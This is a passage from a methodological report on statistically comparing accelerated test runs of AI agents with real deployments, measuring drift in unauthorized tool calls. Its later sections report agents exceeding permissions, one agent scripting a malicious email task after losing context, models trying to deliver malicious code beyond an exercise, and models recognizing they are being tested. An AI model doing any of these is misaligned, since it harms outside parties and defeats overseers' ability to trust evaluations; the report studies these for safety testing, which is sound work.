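Step 2 counts a time point as nearly maximal if its gap is within c × log(m + n)/√(m + n) of the largest gap, where m and n are the numbers of curves and c is a constant the researcher chooses. Dette and Kokot used c = 0.005. With the running example's 36 curves, the cutoff is then 0.003 in whatever units the score uses. Only week 4 qualifies if the laboratory records scores as percentages, but four of the six weeks qualify if it records them as fractions (0.022 instead of 2.2%), because the cutoff is then 0.3 percentage points. The constant has to suit the scale of the score, and the laboratory should choose it before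 the comparison.

The other weakness arises when some weeks are much noisier than others. Suppose the true gap is 0.6 points in a week with few tool calls, where the standard error is 0.3. In another week, the true gap is 0.4 points and the standard error is only 0.05. About a quarter of the time, the noisy week's observed gap will be smaller than the quiet week's by chance. The test then takes its error estimate from the quiet week and will almost always wrongly declare equivalence. Running TOST at every time point would lead to this mistake at most 5% of the time.

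The problem disappears with enough curves, because the noisy week's observed gap settles near its true value. Dette and Kokot prove that their test keeps its error rate as the number of curves grows without limit, and they ran the simulations above with 200 curves. For a few dozen curves with uneven noise, Fogarty and Small's more conservative method is safer.

### Resampling whole deployments

The methods so far treat every curve as independent. But in the lung study, each person supplied many breaths, and breaths from the same person resemble each other. So both papers include a random-effects version, in which each curve is the sum of an overall average, a deviation specific to the person and a deviation specific to the breath. Dette and Kokot average each person's breaths and resample people instead of breaths. Because both devices recorded the same breaths, the bootstrap keeps each person's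 two average curves paired.

In a drift comparison, deployments take the place of people. A pair could be a real deployment's curve and the average curve of several compressed runs that replay its recorded history. The bootstrap would draw pairs, so 12 deployments with 10 replays each would count as 12 observations, not 120. If the compressed runs do not replay particular deployments, the laboratory would resample the deployments and the runs separately, but would still have to keep runs that share a simulated history together.

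The mathematical guarantee for this version requires both the number of groups and the number of curves in each group to grow without limit. A real deployment has one history and so supplies only one real curve. If every group has a single curve, the laboratory can treat the curves (or pairs of curves) as independent observations, so the main difficulty is the number of deployments, not the number of curves from each.

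With 12 pairs and normally distributed differences, the bootstrap slightly underestimates the spread and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate, so at a single time point a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would have a real rate of about 7%. Dette and Kokot simulated scenarios from Fogarty and Small, who simulated 20 people with 20 breaths each. The error rate slightly exceeded 5% in three of the five scenarios, all with a narrow peak in the difference.

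Skewed data could cause a larger error. If 5% of all deployments drifted severely, a sample of 12 would contain none of them 54% of the time, and resampling could not add them. If the sample contained one, about 35% of the bootstrap draws would leave it out and others would include it several times, so the interval would depend heavily on that one deployment.

### Fitting a curve when data are scarce

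With few curves, a laboratory can gain precision by assuming a shape, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues test equivalence between two such fitted curves. Möllenhoff, Bretz and Dette (2019), in *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Fit a curve to each group and find the largest gap between the two fitted curves.
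2. If that gap is below the margin, fit the curves again under the condition that their largest gap equals the margin exactly.
3. Simulate new data from these adjusted curves, adding noise of the size found in the real data. Fit curves to the simulated data without the condition and record their largest gap.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. Declare equivalence if the gap from step 1 is smaller than 95% of the simulated gaps.

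The data are simulated as if the two curves differed just enough to fail. The curves pass if such data would rarely show a gap as small as the observed one.

Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues apply the test to data from 369 patients in a trial of a drug for irritable bowel syndrome. They fit a straight line to the men's responses across five doses, and a curve that levels off for the women's. At the highest dose the fitted curves are about 0.03 apart on the pain scale, so comparing them only there would suggest close agreement. The largest gap is 0.178, at a dose of zero. With a margin of 0.35 the p-value is 0.078, too high for equivalence at the 5% level, but the curves would pass with a margin of 0.4.

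A test that assumes a shape for the curve still needs enough data to detect equivalence. In one set of simulations, the margin was 1 and the true largest gap was 0.5. With 10 observations per group and the lowest noise level, the test detected equivalence only 24% of the time. An older test, which checks a separate interval at each dose, detected it 4% of the time. With 50 observations per group, the rates were 78% and 67%.

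Möllenhoff and colleagues show that the test gains considerable power if the two curves share a parameter. Drift curves may share their starting level, because compressed runs and deployments can begin with the same agent and an empty memory. But the starting levels will match only if the tasks are also similar, since even on the first day an agent may overstep its permissions more often on real requests than on simulated ones. The paper includes a separate equivalence test to check whether a shared parameter is plausible.

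The assumption of independent errors deserves more caution in drift research than in drug trials. Each patient in the trial received one dose, so the errors at different doses were independent. The errors in one agent's weekly scores are not independent, and step 3 would understate the uncertainty if it added independent noise to every score. The laboratory would have to simulate whole runs, including some whose scores start high and stay high.

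The assumed shape can also be wrong. A straight line fitted to deployments whose drift levels off would hide the difference that the test should detect. *Overcoming model uncertainty* (2024) uses model averaging, which combines several candidate shapes. This helps only if at least one candidate resembles the real curve, and smooth candidates will miss a sudden jump.

### Maximum, average or squared distance

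The maximum deviation is one of several ways to measure the distance between two curves. Bastian, Dette and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing regression curves*, use the area between them, which amounts to the average absolute gap. They argue that the maximum is often too restrictive, because a large gap in one small region prevents a finding of similarity even when the curves agree everywhere else. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues also test a squared distance, which gives large gaps more weight. The square root of the average squared gap is in the same units as the curves.

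The table applies all three to two invented differences over 12 weeks.

| Difference between the curves | Largest gap | Average absolute gap | Root of average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points in one week, none in the others | 1.50 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 points in every week | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The maximum detects the brief spike and, at a margin of 0.6, allows the small lasting gap. The average does the reverse if its margin is 0.2. The squared distance is somewhat larger for the spike than for the lasting gap, but a longer observation period would reduce the spike's weight. *Statistical inference for function-on-function linear regression* prefers the maximum because squared distances can classify rather different shapes as similar.

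Either a lasting gap or a spike can be the more harmful error. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a week, the lasting gap puts the compressed runs off by 360 unauthorized calls over the 12 weeks, compared with 150 for the spike. But 150 extra unauthorized calls in one week could overwhelm the people who review them, or point to a failure that would be worse in another deployment. For a safety-related score, the maximum is the better main criterion because, unlike the average, it limits the error in every week.

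A laboratory that also cares about cumulative error can add a test of the average gap, with a tighter margin. If it requires both tests to pass, it needs no correction, for the same reason that the weekly tests needed none. The average should use absolute gaps. In the running example, the signed gaps average −0.19 points because the overstated drift in the last weeks partly cancels the understated drift in the first weeks. The absolute gaps average 0.31 points.

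## Which kind of band should be drawn around a drift curve?

Plots of drift curves often show an average with a shaded band around it, and the shading can mean different things. Three kinds of band are common:

- A confidence band contains the average curve of all deployments, with a stated confidence.
- A prediction band contains the curve of the next deployment, with a stated probability.
- A tolerance band contains a stated share of all deployments' curves, such as 90%, with a stated confidence.

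The table applies all three to the 16 deployments in the running example at week 12, assuming that their scores follow a normal distribution.

| Band | Question about drift | Range at week 12 | Range with unlimited deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 95% | What is the average score? | 1.88% to 2.52% | 2.20% exactly |
| Prediction, 95% | What might the next deployment score? | 0.88% to 3.52% | 1.02% to 3.38% |
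| Tolerance, 90% of deployments with 95% confidence | Where do most deployments score? | 0.74% to 3.66% | 1.21% to 3.19% |

About 30% of deployments would score above 2.52%, so a developer who mistook the confidence band for the range of likely scores would badly underestimate how far some agents drift. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to experiments on agents that learn by trial and error, stresses that confidence intervals shrink toward zero width as runs accumulate. Tolerance intervals approach the true range of scores instead.

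The distinction can be unclear in software. The fdars documentation page *Tolerance Bands* describes tolerance bands as the counterpart of prediction intervals for curves. fdars' tolerance function lets users set the share of curves but not the confidence level, so a laboratory could not use it to support a claim about 90% of deployments with 95% confidence.

### One week or the whole curve

Each range in the table applies to a single week. A pointwise 95% band joins these ranges, so it has a 95% chance of containing the true value in any given week. If the errors in 12 weeks were independent, it would contain all 12 true values only 54% of the time (0.95 to the 12th power). A simultaneous 95% band is wide enough to contain all of them 95% of the time. For an average over many curves and 12 independent weeks, it extends about 2.86 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96.

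Scores from neighboring weeks are usually correlated, which reduces the loss of coverage, but the loss may still be large. Lenhoff et al. (1999), in *Bootstrap prediction and confidence bands*, tested both kinds of band on measurements of people walking. Pointwise bands meant to cover 90% of the curves covered 54%, while simultaneous bands covered 86%. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* warns against treating pointwise bands around patient survival curves as confidence regions for the whole curve.

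Tolerance bands have the same problem. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* calculates its plotted tolerance intervals separately at each time step. If a band held 90% of agents in each of 12 weeks, and the weeks were independent, it would hold only 28% of agents in all 12.

Pointwise intervals are enough for the weekly TOST, but not for a claim that a whole curve lies inside a plotted band.

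### How to build the bands

The bootstrap used for the equivalence tests can also produce a simultaneous confidence band. For each resampled average curve, the computer records the largest distance from the observed average curve, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these distances sets the width of the band.

*Simultaneous Confidence Bands for the Mean of Functional Data* (Degras, 2016) provides software for simultaneous confidence bands and a test that accepts two averages as equal if one lies inside a band around the other. Accepting equality on this basis mistakenly treats a non-significant difference as a match.

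For a prediction band, the bootstrap has to capture how much single curves vary. *Managing variability in the summary and comparison of gait data* describes the method that Lenhoff et al. recommend:

1. Draw curves with replacement, and calculate their average and standard deviation at each time point.
2. Count how many of the original curves stay within C standard deviations of that average throughout.
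3. Repeat this many times to find the average share of curves that a given C covers.
4. Choose the C that covers the desired share, such as 90%.

One unusual curve can widen the band. In an example with a child's knee movements, removing one outlying curve reduced the band's maximum spread by 16%. An outlying drift curve may come from the deployment that most needs attention, so a laboratory should remove it only after finding a fault in the data.

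Functional principal component analysis describes each curve as the average curve plus a few typical deviations, such as "higher throughout" or "rising late". A computer can simulate new curves by varying the size of each deviation, then find a band that contains the desired share of them. *A Geometric Approach for Computing Tolerance Bounds for Elastic Functional Data* (Tucker, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) builds tolerance bands this way and uses a bootstrap to allow for sampling error.

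The method summarizes smooth curves efficiently, but a few typical deviations may not reproduce a sudden spike. *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data* (2013) guarantees coverage only for the simplified version of the next curve, so the guarantee does not apply to a spike that the simplification removes.

*The Importance of Being a Band* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) presents a method that avoids both the simplification and the assumption of a normal distribution. The method, a form of conformal prediction, splits the curves at random into two groups, averages the first group, and measures the maximum deviation of each curve in the second group from that average. With 19 curves in the second group, a 95% band extends above and below the average by the largest of those 19 deviations. The next curve then has a 95% chance of staying inside the band throughout,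 if it comes from the same source as the others.

A 95% band with that guarantee is infinitely wide if the second group has fewer than 19 curves. If the running example's laboratory split its 16 deployments into two groups of eight, a finite band could guarantee at most 89% coverage. The 95% is also an average over repeated studies, so the band from any one study may cover less. A laboratory that wants confidence about the share of deployments its band covers still needs a tolerance band.

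### Does the real curve fall inside the envelope?

An erratic agent will pass more easily than a consistent one if a laboratory judges that compressed runs match reality whenever the real curve falls inside their envelope, the region that the runs cover on a plot. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) uses a related standard for agents that switch to a new underlying model. It counts a change in behavior as identity drift only if the change exceeds the variation between independent runs of the original agent. That is a sensible condition for announcing drift, but treating every smaller change as a match would favor erratic agents in the same way.

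The running example shows the problem at week 4, when the compressed runs average 1.50% and the deployments average 2.00%. The table keeps those averages fixed and varies the number of compressed runs and their spread. The envelope here is a 95% prediction interval, and the last column gives the interval that TOST would compare with the 0.6-point margin.

| Compressed runs | Standard deviation | Envelope | Is 2.00% inside? | 90% interval for the difference |
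|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 points | 1.07% to 1.93% | No | −0.77 to −0.23 |
| 20 | 0.4 points | 0.64% to 2.36% | Yes | −0.80 to −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.2 points | 0.89% to 2.11% | Yes | −0.80 to −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 points | 0.51% to 2.49% | Yes | −0.84 to −0.16 |

Doubling the noise or discarding most of the runs turns a failure into a match. The same changes widen the TOST interval, which makes equivalence harder to show.

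An envelope that joins the lowest and highest scores also widens with more noise, but it narrows with fewer runs. It would typically extend 0.17 points to either side of the average with three runs, 0.37 points with 20, and 0.55 points with 200, which is enough to include the real average. The laboratory could therefore obtain a match by adding runs, even though the half-point gap would remain.

The rule can also reject a good match. If the two averages were identical but the spreads stayed as they are at week 12, only about 53% of deployments would fall inside the 95% prediction interval of the 20 compressed runs, because deployments vary three times as much as those runs.

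### The quality-range check

Drug makers have a better case for a rule of this kind. Burdick (2024), in *Comparability in Accelerated or Stressed Stability Studies Using a Quality Range*, considers a typical accelerated study that compares how fast a drug degrades before and after a manufacturing change. The study measures three lots from each process, three times each, over 28 days. Burdick co-wrote the earlier worked example with degradation slopes, but points out that studies of a practical size may lack the power for the test used there.

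With one slope per lot and three lots on each side, an equivalence test could pass only if the margin exceeded 1.74 standard deviations, even if the observed averages were identical.

Burdick's alternative adapts the quality-range check that the FDA recommends for biosimilars, which are near-copies of existing biological drugs. The FDA's *Development of Therapeutic Protein Biosimilars* (2025) defines the range as the original product's average plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, usually three. The check generally supports similarity if a large enough share of the new product's lots, such as 90%, falls within that range. Burdick applies this check to slopes and calls it a heuristic based on visual comparison.

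In one of Burdick's two data sets, the old and new slopes overlap. In the other, all three new slopes are steeper than all three old ones, which would happen in one study out of 20 if the processes were identical, so even three lots can give some warning of a difference. In the earlier slope example, the new average slope was steeper than every old lot's slope, but it would fall well inside a range of three standard deviations.

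The check avoids one flaw of the envelope rule because the original product sets the range. For drift, the deployments would set the range, and the laboratory would check each compressed run against it. Noisier compressed runs would then fail more often, not less.

But a noisy set of deployments would still widen the range, and a small set would make its width unreliable. With three reference curves, 5% of ranges would extend less than 0.7 true standard deviations to either side of the average, and another 5% would extend more than 5.2. The FDA recommends at least 10 lots of the original product and 6 to 10 of the new one. It advises against tolerance intervals for this purpose because meaningful ones typically require about 30 lots.

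In the running example, the range at week 12 is 2.2 ± 1.8, or 0.4% to 4.0%. Almost every compressed run would fall inside, although the compressed runs vary far too little. More than 99% would still fall inside if their average rose to 3.5%, an error of 1.3 points and over twice the illustrative margin. The FDA guidance says that a distribution biased toward one side of the range may raise concerns, but the count of lots inside the range would not reveal the bias.

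Son, Oh and colleagues object that the method is valid only if the two products already have similar averages and standard deviations, which is much of what a comparison has to establish. A laboratory with a handful of deployments can use the method to spot large mismatches, but a pass does not show equivalence.

### Testing whether the spread matches

Even a precise match between averages can hide a minority of deployments that drift badly. Suppose 1.4% of calls are unauthorized in 90% of deployments, and 9.4% are unauthorized in the other 10%. The average across deployments is 2.2%. Compressed runs that all had rates close to 2.2% could match that average exactly but resemble none of the deployments.

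Real agents can have a steady average drift rate even when their failures are concentrated in certain tasks. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, each model's drift rate had a standard deviation below 2 percentage points across four runs, but tasks that showed drift at least once showed it in about 83% to 86% of their runs. A deployment that received many such tasks could drift far more than the benchmark average.

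A steady average can also hide scattered failures. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, reports that two runs of the same agent can have almost identical success rates but disagree on a meaningful fraction of tasks. It therefore counts the tasks the agent completes in at least one of three runs and the tasks it completes in all three. Similar counts for unauthorized calls would help a laboratory tell concentrated drift from scattered drift.

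Dette and Kokot adapt their test for average curves to check whether the two groups' spread matches. The ratio of the groups' variances has to stay between two limits along the whole curve. The test uses the logarithm of this ratio, so ratios of one half and two are equally far from a perfect match.

Some of Dette and Kokot's simulations use limits of 0.5 and 2 for the variance ratio. In the running example, the deployments have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the compressed runs would need one between about 0.42 and 0.85, but theirs is 0.2. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval for the variance ratio at week 12 runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the spreads are clearly not equivalent.

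Variances are harder to estimate than averages. Even if the 16 deployments and 20 compressed runs had the same observed variance, the 90% interval for the ratio of the variances would run from about 0.43 to 2.23, and the test would still be inconclusive. Passing would require at least about 25 curves on each side, and that many would be enough only if the observed variances were almost identical.

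Dette and Kokot develop their test for variation between breaths from the same patient, but a drift comparison needs the variation between deployments. The laboratory would measure each deployment's deviation from the average deployment, do the same for the compressed runs, and resample the two groups separately. It would also have to give the compressed runs different simulated histories.

Two groups can have equal variances and still differ in their worst cases, which a small sample may miss. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* found that about 20 runs were enough to reveal the variation in a learning algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs. At that failure rate, however, a sample of 20 runs would include no failures 36% of the time.

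A one-sided tolerance limit addresses the worst cases directly. The laboratory records the highest score that each deployment reaches over the 12 weeks. With 29 deployments, it can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all deployments will stay at or below the largest of these scores, whatever the distribution. With the running example's 16 deployments, the confidence would be only about 81%.

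## How are a compressed curve and a real-time curve put on the same time axis?

The running example compares week 4 of the compressed runs with week 4 of the deployments. But a compressed run may get through 12 weeks' worth of requests in two days, so the laboratory has to decide which point in the run counts as week 4. The laboratory needs a clock, meaning a quantity it can count in both settings, and a way to convert that quantity into weeks. If either is wrong, the equivalence test compares the wrong points on the two curves.

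### Candidate clocks

| Clock | What it follows well | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | Changes around the agent, such as new software | Busy and idle deployments age equally fast |
| Interactions | Amount of use | A one-line question counts as much as a long task |
| Tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | Growth of the record the agent works from | A wordier agent ages faster |
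| Memory writes | Drift that comes from stored memories | An agent with a broken memory barely ages |
| Task episodes | Experience carried from task to task | Tasks differ in length and difficulty |

A single measure of time may not be enough to align the two curves. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents one, three or ten earlier tasks, then a final task that depended on what they had learned. Agents with valid experience succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. When a change had made that experience outdated, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Extra tasks hurt performance only when something outside the agent had also changed, so a compressed run with 12 weeks of tasks but no software changes would miss this kind of drift.

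Dates can matter even if nothing else changes. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) keeps an agent's records the same, moves the date past a scheduled event, and tests whether the agent adapts its advice.

Another drawback of tokens and memory writes is that the agent's own behavior drives them. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analysis tasks, agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per user turn late in a task than early on. If an agent went from 12 steps per turn to 7.7, a clock that counted steps would slow down by more than a third, which would hide part of the change in behavior. Incoming requests are a safer default, although users may send fewer of them to an agent that has begun to misbehave.

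*SCLATE* (2026), a platform for training and testing agents that keep learning, uses a simulated clock that follows real time while the agent works and jumps ahead when it is idle. Because the clock shortens only idle time, there is a limit to how much a laboratory can compress a test. An agent that works two hours a day would need 168 hours, or one week, to complete 12 simulated weeks. To finish in two days, the laboratory would have to speed up the agent or leave out about 70% of its work.

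### What a wrong conversion does

Suppose an agent's rate of unauthorized calls starts at 1.0% and rises by r points per 1,000 interactions, and a deployment handles n thousand interactions a week. After t weeks:

score = 1.0 + r × n × t

In this example's real deployments, r is 0.2 and n is 0.5, so the score reaches 2.2% in week 12. The table shows what the laboratory would find with a correct conversion of 500 interactions per week and with a wrong one of 1,000.

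| Drift in the compressed runs, per 1,000 interactions | Interactions counted as a week | Compressed score at "week 12" | Gap from deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points (same as real) | 500 | 2.2% | 0 |
| 0.2 points (same as real) | 1,000 | 3.4% | +1.2 |
| 0.1 points (half as fast) | 500 | 1.6% | −0.6 |
| 0.1 points (half as fast) | 1,000 | 2.2% | 0 |

With the wrong conversion, two agents that drift identically appear 1.2 points apart, and an agent that drifts half as fast as another appears to match it. The mistake can't be detected from the scores, because they depend only on the product of r and n.

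Smaller mistakes in the conversion use up part of the margin. If the laboratory counted 600 interactions as a week, a perfect compressed run would score 0.24 points too high at week 12, which is 40% of a 0.6-point margin. The error is larger where the curve is steeper. On a flat stretch, any conversion gives the same score, so agreement there is no evidence that the conversion is right.

### Curve registration

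Curve registration estimates the conversion between simulated and real time from the curves themselves. The estimate is the function h(t), which matches each real week t to a simulated week, that brings the two curves closest together. The function must always increase so that events stay in order. The simplest version multiplies time by a single factor. Landmark registration lines up recognizable events, such as the start of a steep rise, and more flexible versions stretch some weeks and compress others.

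Registration is useful for describing curves. If every deployment's score jumps from 1% to 3%, but each in a different week, the ordinary average rises gradually and resembles none of the individual curves. Registration lines up the jumps before averaging, which preserves the sudden rise.

In an equivalence test, however, registration removes part of the difference that the laboratory is testing. The compressed runs in the running example failed the whole-curve test, with a largest gap of 0.50 points at week 4. The best single stretch factor, 1.1, reduces the largest gap only to 0.45, and that assumes the compressed runs would have kept rising in a straight line for another week or so.

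A flexible stretch fits much better. It can match real weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8 with simulated weeks 5.6, 8.0, 8.8 and 9.6, where the compressed runs have the same scores, and real week 10 with a point just after simulated week 9.6. If week 12 has to stay in place, the only remaining gap is 0.30 points at that week. With the same 90% intervals as before, all six weeks pass at a margin of 0.6.

The deployments still drift quickly and level off while the compressed runs climb steadily, but registration has moved that difference from the scores into the stretch h. Registration keeps whichever time scale gives the smallest gap, so the remaining gap can't be larger than the gap on the correct scale, provided the correct scale was among the options. Refitting the stretch in every bootstrap sample would account for the noise in h, but passing the equivalence test would still show only that the curves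 match on some time scale, which may not be the real one.

### Keeping the time scale honest

The best remedy is to set the conversion from interactions to weeks before anyone compares scores. Usage logs are enough for this, since they record how many interactions a deployment handles but not how it behaves. The laboratory can also avoid the conversion by plotting each deployment's scores against its own interaction count. If it wants to make a claim about week 12 and knows only that deployments handle 400 to 600 interactions a week, it can run the test at both ends of that range and at points between, and require a pass every time.

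Another option is to fit the stretch on some deployments and test on the others, but this makes the test less precise. If the laboratory used 6 of its 16 deployments for fitting, the 90% interval at week 12 would extend 0.35 points to either side instead of 0.27, and a difference of 0.3 would no longer pass at a margin of 0.6. The laboratory should set aside some compressed runs for fitting too.

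Estimating the stretch factor on separate data keeps it from fitting noise in the test data, but the factor can still absorb a real difference. If compression halves the drift per interaction in every run, the fitted factor will be about 2 on any set of deployments, and the remaining deployments will pass the equivalence test. The compressed runs could still be useful for forecasting if the laboratory reports the factor and checks that it holds for each new version of the agent.

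A separate margin for the time scale addresses this. The laboratory might require the stretch factor to lie between 0.8 and 1.25 and the largest remaining gap to be below 0.6 points. Both tests have to pass, so a factor of 2 would fail however well the stretched curves agreed. The limits of 0.8 and 1.25 are only an illustration, borrowed from the FDA's rule for generic drugs. For a flexible stretch, the margin would limit how far h(t) may differ from t. The stretch that made the curves agree in the running example matched real week 4 with simulated week 8, which would be hard to defend.

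Tucker and colleagues' tolerance bands similarly separate differences in height from differences in timing. But a timing test needs curves that change over time. Every stretch factor fits a flat curve equally well, so the interval for the factor will be too wide to pass.

### Breaks in real curves

During a real 12-week deployment, developers replace the underlying model, often at different times for different users. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a team that kept old and new versions of its software running side by side so that updates would not disrupt agents mid-task. Two deployments in the same calendar week could then be running different versions, and averaging across deployments would make a sudden jump look like a gradual change.

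A break can also occur when the model stays the same. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and helper agents around an unchanged model and checks whether the model can still do earlier tasks. In the worst case, the benchmark's measure of retained performance fell by 34.7%. A laboratory should therefore log changes to tools as well as to models. When a change occurs, it can end the comparison there or make the same change in the compressed runs after the same number of interactions.

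Resets are harder to align. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) found that coding agents left to run freely for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Its researchers therefore restarted the session every hour but kept the agents' memory files. Under that rule, a 12-week deployment would have 2,016 resets and a two-day compressed run would have 48. To keep the two comparable, the laboratory would have to schedule resets by number of interactions, not hours.

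A reset doesn't simply return an agent to its starting state. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report about an agent that lost its context during a task and began working on an unrelated, malicious email task. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. Files left over from earlier work can also affect how an agent performs later. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), three coding agents that inherited such files failed 62% to 81% of the time on tasks they had completed from a clean start. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since an agent that completed a task once might fail it on a second clean attempt.

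*LongDS-Bench* reports that a reset helped agents whose accumulated work was poor and hurt those whose work was good. Part of that pattern could be regression to the mean, because the benchmark grouped tasks by the same scores it then compared with the reset results.

Deployments that end early can bias the real-time curve more than any reset. Suppose 12 of the 16 deployments have a rate of 1.6% at week 8 and the other four have reached 4.0%, for an average of 2.2%. If users shut down those four, the average drops to 1.6% although no agent has improved. Compressed runs that correctly averaged 2.2% from then on would seem to overstate drift by 0.6 points, while runs that never drifted badly would seem to match the real-time curve.

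Deployments that end for reasons unrelated to behavior, such as an expired contract, only make the comparison less precise. For deployments that end because of behavior, the laboratory can apply the users' stopping rule to the compressed runs, then compare the scores, how many runs stop, and when they stop. It should not limit the comparison to deployments that lasted all 12 weeks, since that would exclude the worst cases.

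### What compression itself changes

A laboratory can save a lot of time by giving an agent many short tasks and resetting it after each one, but this removes the accumulation that drives drift. *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026) presents versions of two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, in which conversation history, memory, files and earlier actions carry over between tasks. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents with good scores on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these continuous sessions. Training on sequences of tasks improved their reliability, so the effect of resets may differ between models.

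*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) found a similar gap in everyday projects that can take thousands of steps. Under identical scoring, agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a full project than on the same subtasks in isolation.

Carrying work forward can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared research agents that kept their state across tasks with agents that started each task afresh. The agents that kept their state led by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way to the deadline, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Most of those comparisons used a single pair of runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, one fixed factor can't correct a study with many resets, because the effect of carrying work forward changes so much over time and reverses in some studies.

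Compressed runs also differ from deployments because the agent may recognize them as tests. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%.

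However, only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Such reasoning was much more common in newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. A flat compressed curve could likewise reflect either stable behavior or recognition of the test.

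The trend seems to be continuing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

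Suspicion could also make behavior worse, since a model that believes its targets are fake may see no harm in attacking them. In 89% of runs in the AISI study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Such beliefs may strengthen during a run. Mythos 5 more often answered that the person it was attacking was simulated when researchers questioned it later in its task. In a long compressed run, growing suspicion could therefore change the curve in a way that looks like drift.

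A laboratory can check whether models can tell compressed runs from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish its test transcripts from real deployment data. This check also needs a tolerance margin, such as accuracy within 5 points of the 50% expected from guessing. Showing that a model falls within that margin would take about 270 transcripts, even if its observed accuracy were exactly 50%.

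Running a few agents in real time on the simulated requests would also help. A gap between these real-time runs and the compressed ones would come from compression, and a gap between the real-time runs and the deployments would come from the other differences between the laboratory and real use.

### How far the comparison with drug stability goes

Accelerated stability studies, which use heat to speed up a drug's aging, are only a partial precedent for compressed runs. The studies by Sidor and colleagues and by Burdick compare an old and a new product under the same stress. If heat multiplies both degradation rates by the same factor, researchers can tell which product degrades faster, and by what percentage, without knowing the factor. Comparing a compressed drift curve with a real-time one is like comparing a heated product with one that aged in real time, so any error in the factor becomes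 an error in the estimated difference.

Drug makers who need the factor can use the Arrhenius equation, in which a reaction's rate is proportional to e^(−E/RT). E is the reaction's energy barrier, T is the absolute temperature and R is a constant. Raising the temperature from 25°C to 40°C makes a reaction about 3 times as fast if the barrier is 60 kilojoules per mole, and about 7 times as fast if it is 100. Chemists can estimate the barrier by measuring degradation at several temperatures, but drug makers still store samples under ordinary conditions to confirm the shelf life. No one has established a similar equation for agents.

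The precedent does support a narrower use of compression. A laboratory could compress two versions of an agent in the same way and compare their curves without converting them to real time. This works only if compression affects both versions alike, which may not be true if the newer version is better at recognizing tests.

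## Can a safety threshold set the margin?

Once both curves share a time axis, the verdict depends on the margin, and the 0.6 points used in the earlier calculations was only an illustration. The best argument for basing the margin on safety is that people compare curves to make decisions, such as whether to release an agent or how many staff should check its work. A difference that would change none of these decisions is harmless, however clearly it appears in the data, so the margin should be the smallest difference that would change one. The drift curves don't contain that number, because it depends on how much harm an unauthorized action does and how many such actions people can handle.

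Suppose that each deployment makes 2,000 tool calls a week and that its operator plans staffing from the compressed curve. The reviewers can absorb up to ten unauthorized actions a week beyond the predicted number. The margin is then:

Δ = 10 / 2,000 = 0.5 percentage points

At week 12, the running example fails the equivalence test with this margin. Its 90% interval of 0.03 to 0.57 points corresponds to about 1 to 11 actions a week, so the data do not rule out an error of more than ten. The result is inconclusive, since the best estimate is six, which is within the margin.

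The margin equivalent to a limit of ten actions a week depends on the agent's workload. It is 0.1 points for an agent that makes 10,000 calls a week and 2 points for one that makes 500. A laboratory should therefore state its limit in actions, then use usage logs to convert it to points before anyone sees the scores.

### Margins that change with time or direction

The limit may need to tighten as supervision weakens. Suppose the operator mainly cares about unauthorized actions that reviewers miss, and will accept at most five extra misses a week. If reviewers catch half of all unauthorized actions at first but gradually stop checking, the margin shrinks as follows.

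| Weeks | Share that reviewers catch | Extra actions that leave five uncaught | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 50% | 10 | 0.50 points |
| 5–8 | 25% | 6.7 | 0.33 points |
| 9–12 | 0% | 5 | 0.25 points |

The running example has too few curves to show equivalence at the last of these margins, 0.25 points. Its 90% intervals extend 0.27 points to either side of the observed difference, so the test would fail even if the two observed averages were identical.

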